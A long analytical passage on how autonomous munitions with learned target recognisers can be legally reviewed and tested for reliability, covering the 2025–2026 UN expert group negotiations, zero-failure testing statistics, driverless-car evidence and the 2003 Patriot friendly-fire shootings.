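The second premise is partly right but too strong. Testers who have tried a recogniser in five deserts have some reason to expect similar results in a sixth, but their reason is weaker than an artillery officer's. An officer with results for propellant at 10°C and 30°C can calculate the range at 20°C, because ballistic theory relates range to propellant temperature. No comparable theory relates a recogniser's performance on dry sand and fresh snow to its performance on slush.

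Understandability would help a legal reviewer most here. If engineers could show that the recogniser responds to turrets and tracks, and not to the sand around them, the reviewer would have a reason to expect it to work on other ground. The campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty provision, argues in *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* for a legal requirement of "explicability" that would rule out some kinds of system and give national weapon reviews a basis for scrutiny. The effect would depend largely on how strictly states read the requirement. If it meant giving a reason for every score, it could exclude most modern image recognisers, including some that perform very well in tests. A requirement to show which visible features drive the scores would be easier to meet and would still give the reviewer much of the benefit.

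Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement by an international coalition that wants a treaty, puts the second premise in terms of testing. The coalition warned that realistic simulations can only indicate how "simpler, deterministic" autonomous weapons will behave, and that testers could not reliably assess more complex ones this way. The warning groups simplicity with determinism, but a frozen recogniser is deterministic and far from simple. It is hard to test because of the number of different scenes it can encounter, so making a weapon deterministic would not remove the difficulty.

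#### Approval for limited conditions

The main reply to the argument is that a review can approve a weapon for only some conditions. The reviewer might approve the munition for open desert, in daylight, against armoured vehicles, at least 5 km from any town, for flights of up to 30 minutes. Nobody would then need to foresee what it would do in a city, because using it there would be unlawful. The experts' 2025 draft relied on the same idea when it proposed that states limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, so that the people responsible for the weapon can adequately anticipate its effects.

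Limiting the type of target can reduce how much commanders need to foresee. The ICRC wants states to use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, missiles and warships. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) compares these with a civilian bus that has carried troops for a time. The bus may be a lawful target in the morning and back in civilian service before the munition arrives. A tank's status is much less likely to change in that time.

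One objection is that limits help only if the people in combat can recognise them. Suppose an approval lists its conditions in terms that a crew can check. The crew can then tell whether it is within them, but the approval is safe only if the recogniser performs near its tested level in every approved condition, and nobody has a complete list of the conditions in which it does.

Suppose the recogniser depends heavily on the short, dark shadow under a vehicle, and testers flew it only around midday. The seemingly cautious limit "open desert, in daylight" would still include the hour before sunset, when shadows are long and unlike any the recogniser was trained or tested on. The crew could follow the approval exactly and still use the weapon in conditions in which nobody had tested it.

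Conditions may also change after launch. A road that was empty at noon could be full of tractors and buses half an hour later because people are fleeing the fighting. The munition would still be in open desert, in daylight, within its permitted area. If the crew had no radio link, they could not intervene even if they knew about the traffic.

These difficulties call for narrower limits, but some limits are still useful. Reviewers can set limits well inside the tested conditions, such as two hours either side of midday, shorten the flight, and require a crew to observe the area just before launch. They can also find out whether ordinary crews, tired and under fire, can tell if the approved conditions hold. If crews cannot, reviewers should not count that limit in the weapon's favour.

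The argument therefore succeeds against open-ended approvals, such as approving a munition for use against "armoured vehicles" in general. It does not show that a state could never approve a frozen recogniser for a narrow use. But narrowing the approval makes the weapon less useful to a commander and makes it more tempting to stretch the limits in an emergency.

The argument is much stronger against a model that learns in use, because its behaviour can change even while the conditions stay the same. The 2025 draft addressed this only in part. It called for states to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. Mission parameters would normally include the area and the class of target. A recogniser could alter its internal values in flight and start classifying different objects as tanks,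 while the target class in its instructions remained "tanks".

### The Red Cross position and the UN text

The ICRC has argued since 2021 that states should rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons. It meant weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, so its position covers both understandability and operational predictability. It also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest. It repeated the call in November 2026, when it urged states to agree on a binding treaty.

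The ICRC's position concerns a weapon's effects, which depend on both its design and its use. The same munition could be acceptable over an empty desert and unpredictable, in this sense, over a town. The position is therefore stricter than a review that checks only the machine, but it could still allow a weapon with a learned component if the user can confine it tightly enough.

The UN experts worked under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Their task from 2024 to 2026 was to agree on elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The invented munition would fall within the group's working definition. As the chair explained it, the definition distinguishes between a class of targets and a specific group that the attackers themselves have identified, much as the American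 directive does.

The wording on predictability was dropped from the drafts and later restored. The December 2025 text did not use "predictable" or "reliable" at all, and relied on the prohibition based on effects that people cannot anticipate and limit. In March 2026 Stop Killer Robots asked the group to restore its wording on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The July draft contained all four. According to the ICRC's working paper, that draft required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable", and kept the prohibition based on effects.

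The ICRC supported using the prohibition and the requirement on functions together. The prohibition sets out when a commander may not use a weapon, while the requirement sets out what engineers have to demonstrate before a commander receives it. The prohibition in the July draft dealt with operational predictability, one of the four properties, and the requirement on functions came closer to another, technical predictability.

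Several delegations asked what "adequately" would mean. Singapore's delegate said that the United Arab Emirates and others kept raising questions about the standard of predictability and reliability, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. On 3 September the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not think the terms were agreed in the law of war or had a shared meaning. He had added explanations of each term to the revised draft (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript).

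Despite these explanations, the final report that the group adopted early on 5 September does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Human Rights Watch blames Russia, the United States and other states for weakening widely supported parts of the text, but does not say which of them objected to these four words. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that Russia and the United States prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and that the United States wanted flexibility in the text, including on human judgement.

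The closest surviving requirement is that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". When the chair presented the report to diplomats the following week, he said that its measures to reduce risk rest on this requirement, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. An earlier draft would have had states ensure that people do understand the weapons' use and effects. The chair said he changed this because understanding is difficult to ensure. The new wording is easier to satisfy. A ministry could argue that it complies if the munition's makers can understand its effects, even if the crew that launches it does not.

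The prohibition based on effects is probably still in the adopted text. Human Rights Watch does not list it among the deletions, and a few hours before the adoption Turkey listed the paragraph containing it among those with mandatory wording. But Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, also said, according to the automatic United Nations transcript, that the report creates no new legal obligations and that each state should carry out legal reviews under its existing ones.

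For a legal reviewer, the deletion probably matters less than the campaigners fear. Existing law already forbids attacks whose effects nobody can limit, and a reviewer cannot apply that rule without asking what the weapon will do. The deletion matters more to anyone who has to write a specification, because "adequately predictable and reliable" at least gave them a reason to examine the recogniser and ask how predictable it had to be. The states that objected were right that the phrase had no agreed standard, but "can be understood" has none either.

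The CCW's review conference in Geneva ended early on Saturday 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that members agreed to give the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, which the UN secretary-general had wanted them to conclude by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had voted in support of negotiations in the General Assembly's disarmament committee the month before.

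That majority may not be enough to bring back the word "predictable". The expert group adopts its texts by consensus, and Turkey said in September that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

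## How reliability is measured and how much testing it takes

The June memorandum's definition of reliability doesn't include a number. Engineers measure reliability as the probability that a system performs as intended under stated conditions and for a stated amount of use, called exposure. The claim "the munition is 99% reliable" specifies neither, so nobody can test it. It could mean that 99 in 100 flights over summer desert end without a wrong strike, or that the recogniser labels 99 in 100 images correctly. The hypothetical munition could easily meet the image-labelling standard but fail the flight standard.

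Software does not wear out, but its reliability still depends on the conditions of use. A program handles some inputs correctly and others incorrectly, and its failure rate depends on how often it receives the inputs it mishandles. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, noted that the reliability of an operating system differs greatly from one site to another, and that nobody could calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

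### Choosing a unit of exposure

The right unit for measuring reliability depends on how failures cause harm. Littlewood and Strigini suggest measuring a reactor's emergency shutdown system by the probability that it fails when needed. They suggest measuring an aircraft's flight controls by the failure rate per flight, because dangerous failures are most likely at take-off and landing, however long the cruise.

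A failure rate per flight hour suits the munition's engine. A rate per strike suits a commander, who wants to know how many strikes will hit the wrong thing, but it varies with how many tanks and tractors are in the area. The recogniser's 1% false alarm rate is measured per non-target seen, which suits that component.

Reviewers can convert one unit into another if they know the exposure. If the recogniser wrongly accepts each non-target with probability p, and the munition sees m of them in a flight, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is

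P = 1 − (1 − p)^m.

If a weapon has a 1% chance of mistaking each non-target for a target, and it encounters 30 non-targets in a flight, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26%. To reduce that to 1 flight in 100, the engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 1 in 3,000 non-targets. This assumes that the rate is the same for every object and that one error does not make another more likely, and both assumptions are doubtful.

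### The zero-failure rule

Suppose testers run n trials and see no failure. What have they learned?

If the true probability of failure is p and the trials are independent, the chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)^n. When this chance is 5% or less, a failure probability of p or more would make the clean record very surprising, and the testers can reject it at 95% confidence. They therefore need

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

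For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the upper limit on the failure probability after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. If one trial fails, testers have to consider the chance of at most one failure, and the limit rises to about 4.74/n.

| Failure probability to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 470 |
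| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

Directive 3000.09 sets neither a maximum failure probability nor a confidence level. A programme office that chose a maximum failure probability of 1% and a confidence level of 95% would need 299 flights without a wrong strike, all flown under the conditions for which it seeks approval.

The 95% confidence level describes the test procedure. A munition that fails in at least 1% of flights would pass a 299-flight test at most about one time in 20. This protection weakens if the makers can repeat the test. Suppose the munition fails in 1% of flights, and after each failed test the engineers make a repair that changes nothing and start another 299 flights. Over ten attempts, they have about a 40% chance of passing at least once. Reviewers should therefore ask how many test series there were, including those that failed.

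The rule can also reject a good weapon. A munition that fails in 1 flight in 1,000, a tenth of the allowed rate, would still fail at least once in 299 flights about a quarter of the time. A larger test that allows a few failures is less likely to reject good weapons, but it costs more.

### Repeated passes over the same ground

The derivation assumes that trials are independent, which weapon trials seldom are. Suppose testers fly the munition over 30 scenes containing non-targets, 100 times each, without a wrong acceptance. The rule treats these as 3,000 independent trials and gives a limit of 0.1%. But if the recogniser correctly rejects a tractor beside a barn, it will probably do so again 20 minutes later, so the second pass adds little evidence.

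Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If each scene has k passes and the results within a scene have correlation r, the effective number of trials is

n_eff = n / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With n = 3,000, k = 100 and r = 0.5, this gives 3,000 / 50.5, or about 59. The upper limit on the failure probability is then about 5%, roughly 50 times higher than the testers thought.

More passes over the same scenes hardly help. If the testers had made 1,000 passes over each of the 30 scenes, 30,000 in all, the effective number would have risen only from 59 to 60. If they had spread the original 3,000 passes over 300 scenes, ten at each, the effective number would have been about 545 and the limit about 0.55%. A reviewer should therefore ask for the number of different scenes before the number of passes.

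The correction is rough because it comes from work on averages, and because testers who have seen no failures cannot estimate r from their own data and must assume a value or borrow one from an earlier system. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) treats the problem more directly, using a model with one unknown for the overall chance of failure and another for the chance that a failure is immediately followed by another.

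### The limits for very reliable software

In the early 1990s several researchers asked whether testing could show that software was reliable enough for an airliner, which usually means fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. In 1993 the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that it could not. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, they calculated that testers would have to run one copy for about 1.14 million years, or 10,000 copies at once for 114 years, before they could expect to see a failure.

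Finding and repairing faults does not remove the need for long testing, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear early and the rest are rare and slow to find. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from the testing of a command and control system, total testing time was about 22 times the system's average time between failures by the 40th failure, and about 70 times by the 130th. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

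They also calculated what an observer with no other information can conclude from a failure-free record. After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that the next failure will come within another 1,000 hours. An observer who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants even odds of a million hours without failure must be nearly that confident before testing begins.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are far more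 common than deaths, so a few million miles without an injury could show that the injury rate was acceptable.

How far these results apply to the munition depends on the failure rate a ministry requires, because the reliability targets in these papers are extreme. A munition that makes one wrong strike in 100 half-hour flights has a failure rate of 0.02 per hour. Butler and Finelli would class that as low reliability, and the table above shows that testers could demonstrate it. If a ministry wanted one wrong strike in a million flights, the papers' results would apply in full.

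Butler and Finelli also found an exception. A system that receives inputs slowly in service, but that testers can run quickly, may need only days or years of testing. A recogniser partly fits, because a computer can score a million stored images far faster than an aircraft could collect them. But they warned that testers must also work out whether each answer was right, which for a recogniser means knowing, for example, what was actually under a camouflage net.

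### Getting more from fewer trials

Bayesian methods can reduce the number of trials needed by taking into account what reviewers already know. They start with a degree of belief in the system's reliability and update it as results arrive. The danger is that an optimistic programme manager will start with too much belief. Conservative Bayesian inference limits this risk by requiring only a few beliefs from the assessor, then calculating the lowest confidence consistent with those beliefs and the test results.

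Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, derive the bounds for a classifier that can make false alarms and misses. With no failures in n trials, their result simplifies to

confidence = a(1 − g)^n / [a(1 − g)^n + (1 − a)(1 − b)^n],

where b is the failure probability the assessor wants to rule out, g is a stricter target that the engineers aimed for, and a is the assessor's confidence before the trials that they met it. For the munition, take b = 1 in 100 and g = 1 in 1,000 per flight. An assessor who starts out 90% confident needs 83 clean flights to reach 95%, in place of 299. One who starts at 50% needs 326, more than the plain rule requires.

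Most of the reduction in testing therefore comes from the starting belief, and a reviewer should examine that belief as closely as the flights. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that high prior confidence could reduce the testing of self-driving cars to a feasible level. Salako and Muhammad suggest basing the belief on independent tests, studies of robustness and experience with similar systems, and using formal methods for questioning experts, as American nuclear regulators have done. A good record with earlier products helps less than people expect. If a maker's last five recognisers all met their targets and nothing else is known, the chance that the sixth will meet its target is 6/7, or about 86%, by a formula in Littlewood and Strigini.

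Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor in a self-driving car that fails once after a long run without errors. Under one set of assumptions, an assessor who knows whether the error was a false alarm or a miss loses all confidence in the monitor, and no number of later successes restores it. An assessor who knows only that some error occurred can regain confidence after a finite number of successes. A less detailed record should not lead to a more favourable verdict, as it does here. The figures in the example are illustrative, but trial records for the munition should still list missed tanks separately from tractors wrongly accepted as targets, which is easy to do.

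Importance sampling also reduces the number of trials needed. Testers use difficult scenes more often than they occur in service, then give each of those results less weight to compensate. If tractors half covered by tarpaulins make up 1 in 1,000 non-targets in service and 1 in 10 in the test, each one the recogniser wrongly accepts as a target counts as a hundredth of a failure. To set this weight, testers must know how common these tractors are in service. Traffic engineers can estimate such frequencies from years of road data, but nobody has comparable data for the next war. An enemy who learns that tarpaulins confuse the recogniser will also change the frequency on purpose.

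Testers can also search for failures directly, usually in simulation. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that searches for unknown dangerous events in traffic and estimates how often crashes occur. In about 6,000 runs, the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate. This result is useful because it required no real crashes. However, the researchers gave the planner perfect information about the objects around it. An equivalent test of the munition would tell it which vehicles were tanks, so it would not test the recogniser.

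Engineers can repair any failure that a search finds. If the search finds none, a reviewer cannot derive a failure rate from that result, because the zero-failure rule does not apply to scenes that a program chose for being difficult. The reviewer can still take some reassurance from the result if the same search has caught known faults in other systems.

### What driverless cars have shown since

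Ten years after the RAND report, driverless cars have nearly reached its figure of 275 million miles, mostly by carrying passengers. In September 2026 Waymo, which runs robotaxis in American cities, reported that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver. It also reported 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death.

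These are the company's own figures, but other evidence is consistent with them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than among drivers in general. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an earlier comparison, covering 7.1 million miles, found an 80% lower rate of crashes with a reported injury.

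Kalra and Paddock were right that a few million miles could settle the question of injuries, and that serious harm would take much longer. Their calculations also apply to each place separately. Of the 220 million miles that Waymo had recorded by March 2026, about 90% were in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, and only 5.4 million were in Atlanta. Even if nobody had died in a Waymo crash in Atlanta, the 3/n rule would exclude only a death rate above about 56 per 100 million miles, some 50 times the human average. Using the combined total to judge safety in Atlanta assumes that driving there is much like driving in Phoenix. That may well be true of American cities, but Quartz (2026) noted that all the miles were on urban roads that the company had mapped in advance.

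A weapons programme could release a system gradually, as Waymo did, and collect evidence while it is in use, but it could not build up as much operating experience. A robotaxi drives every day and its owner learns about nearly every crash, whereas a munition flies once, in a place its crew may never reach, and people might never find out what it hit.

### Live firings and older missiles

Weapons programmes usually have very few live firings. The American navy's AARGM-ER is a missile that homes in on enemy radars, much as the Harpy does. *Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile*, a report by the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reports four attempted firings in this stage of testing so far. Three were in the 2025 financial year, and one of those succeeded. The office said it had too little data for even a preliminary assessment. The navy still plans to declare the missile ready for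 initial use before the formal operational test begins.

Even successful missile programmes fire few test shots. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *It's Official* reported that an independent board scored 15 successes in 16 shots for the JASSM, an air-launched cruise missile, which cleared the way for a production contract. Defense Daily, citing the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, reported that a longer-range version succeeded in 20 of its 21 operational test flights. Statistically, these results are weak evidence of reliability. At 95% confidence, one failure in 16 is consistent with a true failure rate as high as 26%, and one in 21 with a rate as high as about 21%.

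A recogniser needs 299 trials, although the air force bought cruise missiles after only 16. The usual explanation is that the 16 shots were a small part of the evidence. Engineers had physical models of how the missile flies, how its motor burns and how its warhead breaks up, and they used live shots to check those models. They can then use the models for untested ranges, as artillery officers do for untested propellant temperatures.

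Engineers can also test the parts of a missile separately. If the motor works 99% of the time in bench tests, the guidance 98% and the fuze 97%, and they fail independently, the missile works about 94% of the time (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97). The one JASSM that failed in the series of 16 did not detonate, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *JASSM Success*. Engineers can investigate a fault like that on a bench, without firing 299 more missiles. They can also build in a margin, such as a wing that can carry 1.5 times the largest load it will ever meet.

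Littlewood and Strigini explain why these methods work poorly for software. The methods depend on continuity, meaning that a small change in conditions has a small effect, and on a known stress that engineers can raise until something breaks. Software instead tends to fail on particular combinations of events, which need not be stressful in any obvious sense.

A learned component falls between a wing and ordinary software in how well tests predict its behaviour under untested conditions. Some of its behaviour follows physics. A tank covers fewer pixels from farther away, so testers who measure detection at 1 km and 3 km have some reason to expect a result in between at 2 km. Small changes in an image also usually cause small changes in the score. But nothing in the training limits how steeply the score can change, and no theory lists the visible features that matter. Engineers can raise the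 threshold as a safety margin, but they cannot calculate how much protection it gives against an object the recogniser has never seen.

The argument from older missiles therefore holds for most of the munition, since its motor, fuze and boundary rules need no more live firings than a conventional weapon's. It fails for the recogniser, because there is no physical model for a few shots to confirm. It may not fully hold for some older weapons either. A seeker that has to tell a radar from a decoy is also hard to model, and the test office, DOT&E, has asked for more data to validate the AARGM-ER's simulations. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E accepts that live tests of every combat scenario are "simply not feasible" and that simulation has to fill the gap, provided testers keep checking it against physical results.

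Testing a recogniser does not require live firings. The test office wants the navy to make more captive-carry flights, in which the missile stays attached to an aircraft while its sensors work. Testers could similarly carry the munition's camera over 300 different places, record what the recogniser would have struck, and send people to check what was there. This large but feasible trial could support a claim of about 1 wrong strike in 100 flights. A claim of 1 in 10,000 would need some 30,000 different places, so a ministry that wants that standard will have to get part of its evidence from other sources.

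## Unintended engagements as a test criterion

Testers must decide what counts as a failure before a trial can produce a failure rate. Directive 3000.09 mainly addresses one kind of failure, the unintended engagement. The Department of Defense defines this as the use of force against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets" of American military operations. The definition includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the commander's intent and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when its members may fire) allow.

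### A record of intent

Applying this definition requires knowing what the commander intended as well as what the weapon hit. If the commander wanted to stop an enemy company and the hypothetical munition destroys one of its tanks, the strike was intended, whereas destroying an ally's tank would be an unintended engagement, even though a test set would label both tanks "armoured vehicle".

CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, found that its forces had mistaken a civilian, Lutfi Hasan Masto, for an Al Qaeda target and killed him. It also concluded that the strike complied with the law of armed conflict and Defense Department policies. Presumably the people who fired meant to hit the man they were watching and were wrong about who he was. An image recogniser that labelled him "person" would have been right, so his death can be classified as an unintended engagement only if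 there is a record of whom they were looking for. The case also shows that a strike can be lawful and still be unintended, so a favourable legal review does not establish whether a weapon meets this criterion.

Testers need the commander's intent in writing before each trial flight. The record should state whose vehicles the commander wants to hit, in what condition, where and until what time, and how much damage to the surroundings is acceptable. A commander who writes it after the flight will be tempted to describe whatever the munition hit as the target.

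With an autonomous weapon, the commander can state the intended targets only as a description, and a vague description means fewer engagements count as unintended. If the recorded description is only "armoured vehicles", a strike on a burnt-out tank or an ally's tank counts as intended. Reviewers should check that the description is as specific as the orders a commander would give in combat.

Collateral damage needs its own entry in the record. The munition might hit the right tank and also kill people queuing for water beside it. Testers can't judge that result from the recogniser's score, because they need to know how far the warhead's fragments travel and who was nearby.

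### Four ways to hit the wrong thing

A weapon like the munition can cause an unintended engagement in at least four ways, and a set of labelled images provides good evidence about only one of them.

| Route | Example | What an image test set can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recognition | The recogniser accepts a tractor as a tank | The error rate, for the kinds of object and scene in the set |
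| Right recognition of something that troops may not attack, or that the commander does not want to attack | A tank whose crew has surrendered, an abandoned tank, or a tank beside a school | Very little, because "armoured vehicle" is the correct label |
| Enemy deception | A decoy draws the munition away from the real tanks | Errors caused by the tricks that testers thought to include |
| Use outside the approved conditions | A crew launches a munition approved for open desert over a town | How the recogniser scores images of towns, if the set has any, but not how often crews will do this |

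Better labels would help in some cases where the recogniser identifies an object correctly but the strike is still wrong. For example, testers could label images of tanks flying a white flag and measure whether the recogniser rejects them. But a crew may have surrendered by radio, and a school can look like any other low building from the air. In those cases the image does not show why the strike would be wrong, so more training images would not help. The munition would need another source of information, or the commander would have to keep it away from places where such cases could arise.

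An abandoned tank is a less clear case. It may still be a lawful target, since the enemy could recover it, and some commanders would want it destroyed. Others would not want to use a munition on it, or would know that families were sheltering behind it. Whether a strike on the tank counts as unintended can therefore depend on the operation.

Whether a weapon is used outside its approved conditions depends mostly on the people operating it. Testers can study this by giving ordinary crews a map, a time limit and a confusing situation, then seeing where they launch.

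### The same recogniser in two places

Even for wrong recognition, the share of strikes that will be wrong depends partly on how many real targets are present, so the error rate from a test set is not enough to calculate it.

Suppose the munition's recogniser examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are armoured. It detects 95% of the armoured vehicles, so it nominates 19 as targets. It also wrongly nominates 1% of the other 980, or about 10. About a third of its nominations are therefore wrong.

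Now suppose that the same recogniser, with the same threshold, is used in a place where only 2 of the 1,000 vehicles are armoured. On average, it nominates 1.9 of them and about 10 vehicles that are not armoured, so about 84% of its nominations are wrong.

If b is the share of vehicles that are armoured, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

share of nominations that are wrong = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + db].

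With the munition's figures, half the nominations are wrong when about 1 vehicle in 96 is armoured. To keep the wrong share below 10%, at least 87 of every 1,000 vehicles must be armoured. The munition's test set had a similar mixture, with 1,000 armoured vehicles and 10,000 other objects, and about 9.5% of the recogniser's nominations were wrong. A reviewer who expected the same share in the field would greatly underestimate it in most places with civilian traffic.

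A single munition destroys itself on its first strike, so it never assesses every vehicle on the list. But if it encounters the vehicles in random order and attacks the first one it accepts, its chance of striking a wrong target is about equal to the share of nominations that are wrong. If the tanks left before it arrived, any strike will hit a wrong target.

Reviewers can therefore say only that a weapon meets the criterion on unintended engagements in a particular setting, not that a recogniser meets it on its own. They could write the setting into the approval, for example by allowing launches only where recent reconnaissance has found many armoured vehicles and little other traffic. The approval would then depend on the quality of the reconnaissance.

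#### Raising the threshold

The table gives the average number of nominations among 1,000 vehicles in each place when the makers raise the threshold. It uses invented figures for two higher settings.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | With 20 armoured vehicles | With 2 armoured vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 95% | 1% | 19 right, 9.8 wrong (34% wrong) | 1.9 right, 10 wrong (84% wrong) |
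| Higher | 70% | 0.1% | 14 right, 1 wrong (7% wrong) | 1.4 right, 1 wrong (42% wrong) |
| Very high | 20% | 0.01% | 4 right, 0.1 wrong (2% wrong) | 0.4 right, 0.1 wrong (20% wrong) |

Moving from the present threshold to the higher one avoids about nine wrong nominations, whether 20 vehicles are armoured or only two. It loses five correct nominations when 20 are armoured but an average of only half a correct one when two are, so the case for a high threshold is stronger when targets are rarer.

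A tank that the weapon fails to detect is never an unintended engagement, because the weapon used no force. Testers who counted only unintended engagements would therefore give a perfect score to a munition that never attacked, a result that the directive's wording on "never engaging targets" rules out. Undetected tanks also go on to kill the commander's own troops. A reviewer should ask for both the detection rate and the share of engagements that were unintended, measured at the same threshold and for the same mixture of vehicles.

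### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. Its computer classifies what the radar detects using criteria that people programmed, rather than machine learning.

On the night of 22 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

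The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, names eight contributory factors. One was that the classification criteria were very broad, because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, and the Tornado's descent met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The army had trained the battery's crew to engage early and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that the aircraft's crew did not know about. If the battery had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft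 as its flight path changed.

The American inquiry put more weight on the aircraft's IFF failure. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news story, Central Command officials said this failure had led the Patriot to misidentify the Tornado, and the battery had followed its procedures and rules of engagement. The British account is more useful to a tester. IFF equipment will sometimes fail, so a test of an air defence system should include friendly aircraft that do not respond to IFF signals.

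Eleven days later, a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet near Karbala in Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Accounts of what happened differ. *Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* (Newdick, 2026) relays a summary of the official inquiry, according to which two batteries each mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Because their reports agreed, the operators became "increasingly confident" that the missile was real, and their command centre then ordered the launch.

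Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, gives a different account. He is an army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years and led the army's study of its operators after the shootings. He writes that radar interference had produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion level told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile where it had been sent, and its seeker picked up White's aircraft instead.

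If Hawley is right, nobody in command had decided to fire when the launch happened. In the official version, people did decide to fire, but at a missile that did not exist. White's death is an unintended engagement either way, but the two versions would lead testers to look for different faults, one in how operators reach agreement and the other in how the controls respond to an ambiguous order.

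The large number of friendly aircraft made such mistakes much more likely. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during 30 days of war and nine Patriot engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. It concluded that even very unlikely failures could lead to friendly losses. Two aircraft in 41,000 flights is about 1 in 20,000, although many of those flights never came near a Patriot. By Hawley's count, however, 2 of the system's 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. The board found that the system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

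#### What the tests had covered

The Patriot had passed through formal operational testing before the war. *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System*, the Pentagon test office's report for the 2004 financial year, reports that the newest version had proved effective against "a limited set of threats". But the testers had only one flight simulator, so they could test only one battery at a time and could not have seen how two batteries might reinforce each other's mistake. The office recommended testing during exercises with allied forces and large numbers of different aircraft, and repeated the recommendation a year later in *PATRIOT/MEADS CAP*.

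However, the military already had warnings of this danger from its exercises. Boese reported in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* that the Patriot had targeted friendly aircraft twice in a March 2000 evaluation, and that an April 2002 exercise had also produced simulated engagements of friendly forces. The Defense Science Board found that IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a proper repair. Gaps in the formal tests therefore explain only part of what went wrong. Reviewers of a new weapon should ask for exercise records as well as the official test report.

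After the Hornet was lost, the Air Force barred the Patriot batteries from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this permission often takes too long to obtain against a ballistic missile. The batteries fired no more Patriots in that war. The restriction was close to a policy of never engaging, which the directive now rejects, and it did no harm only because no more ballistic missiles came.

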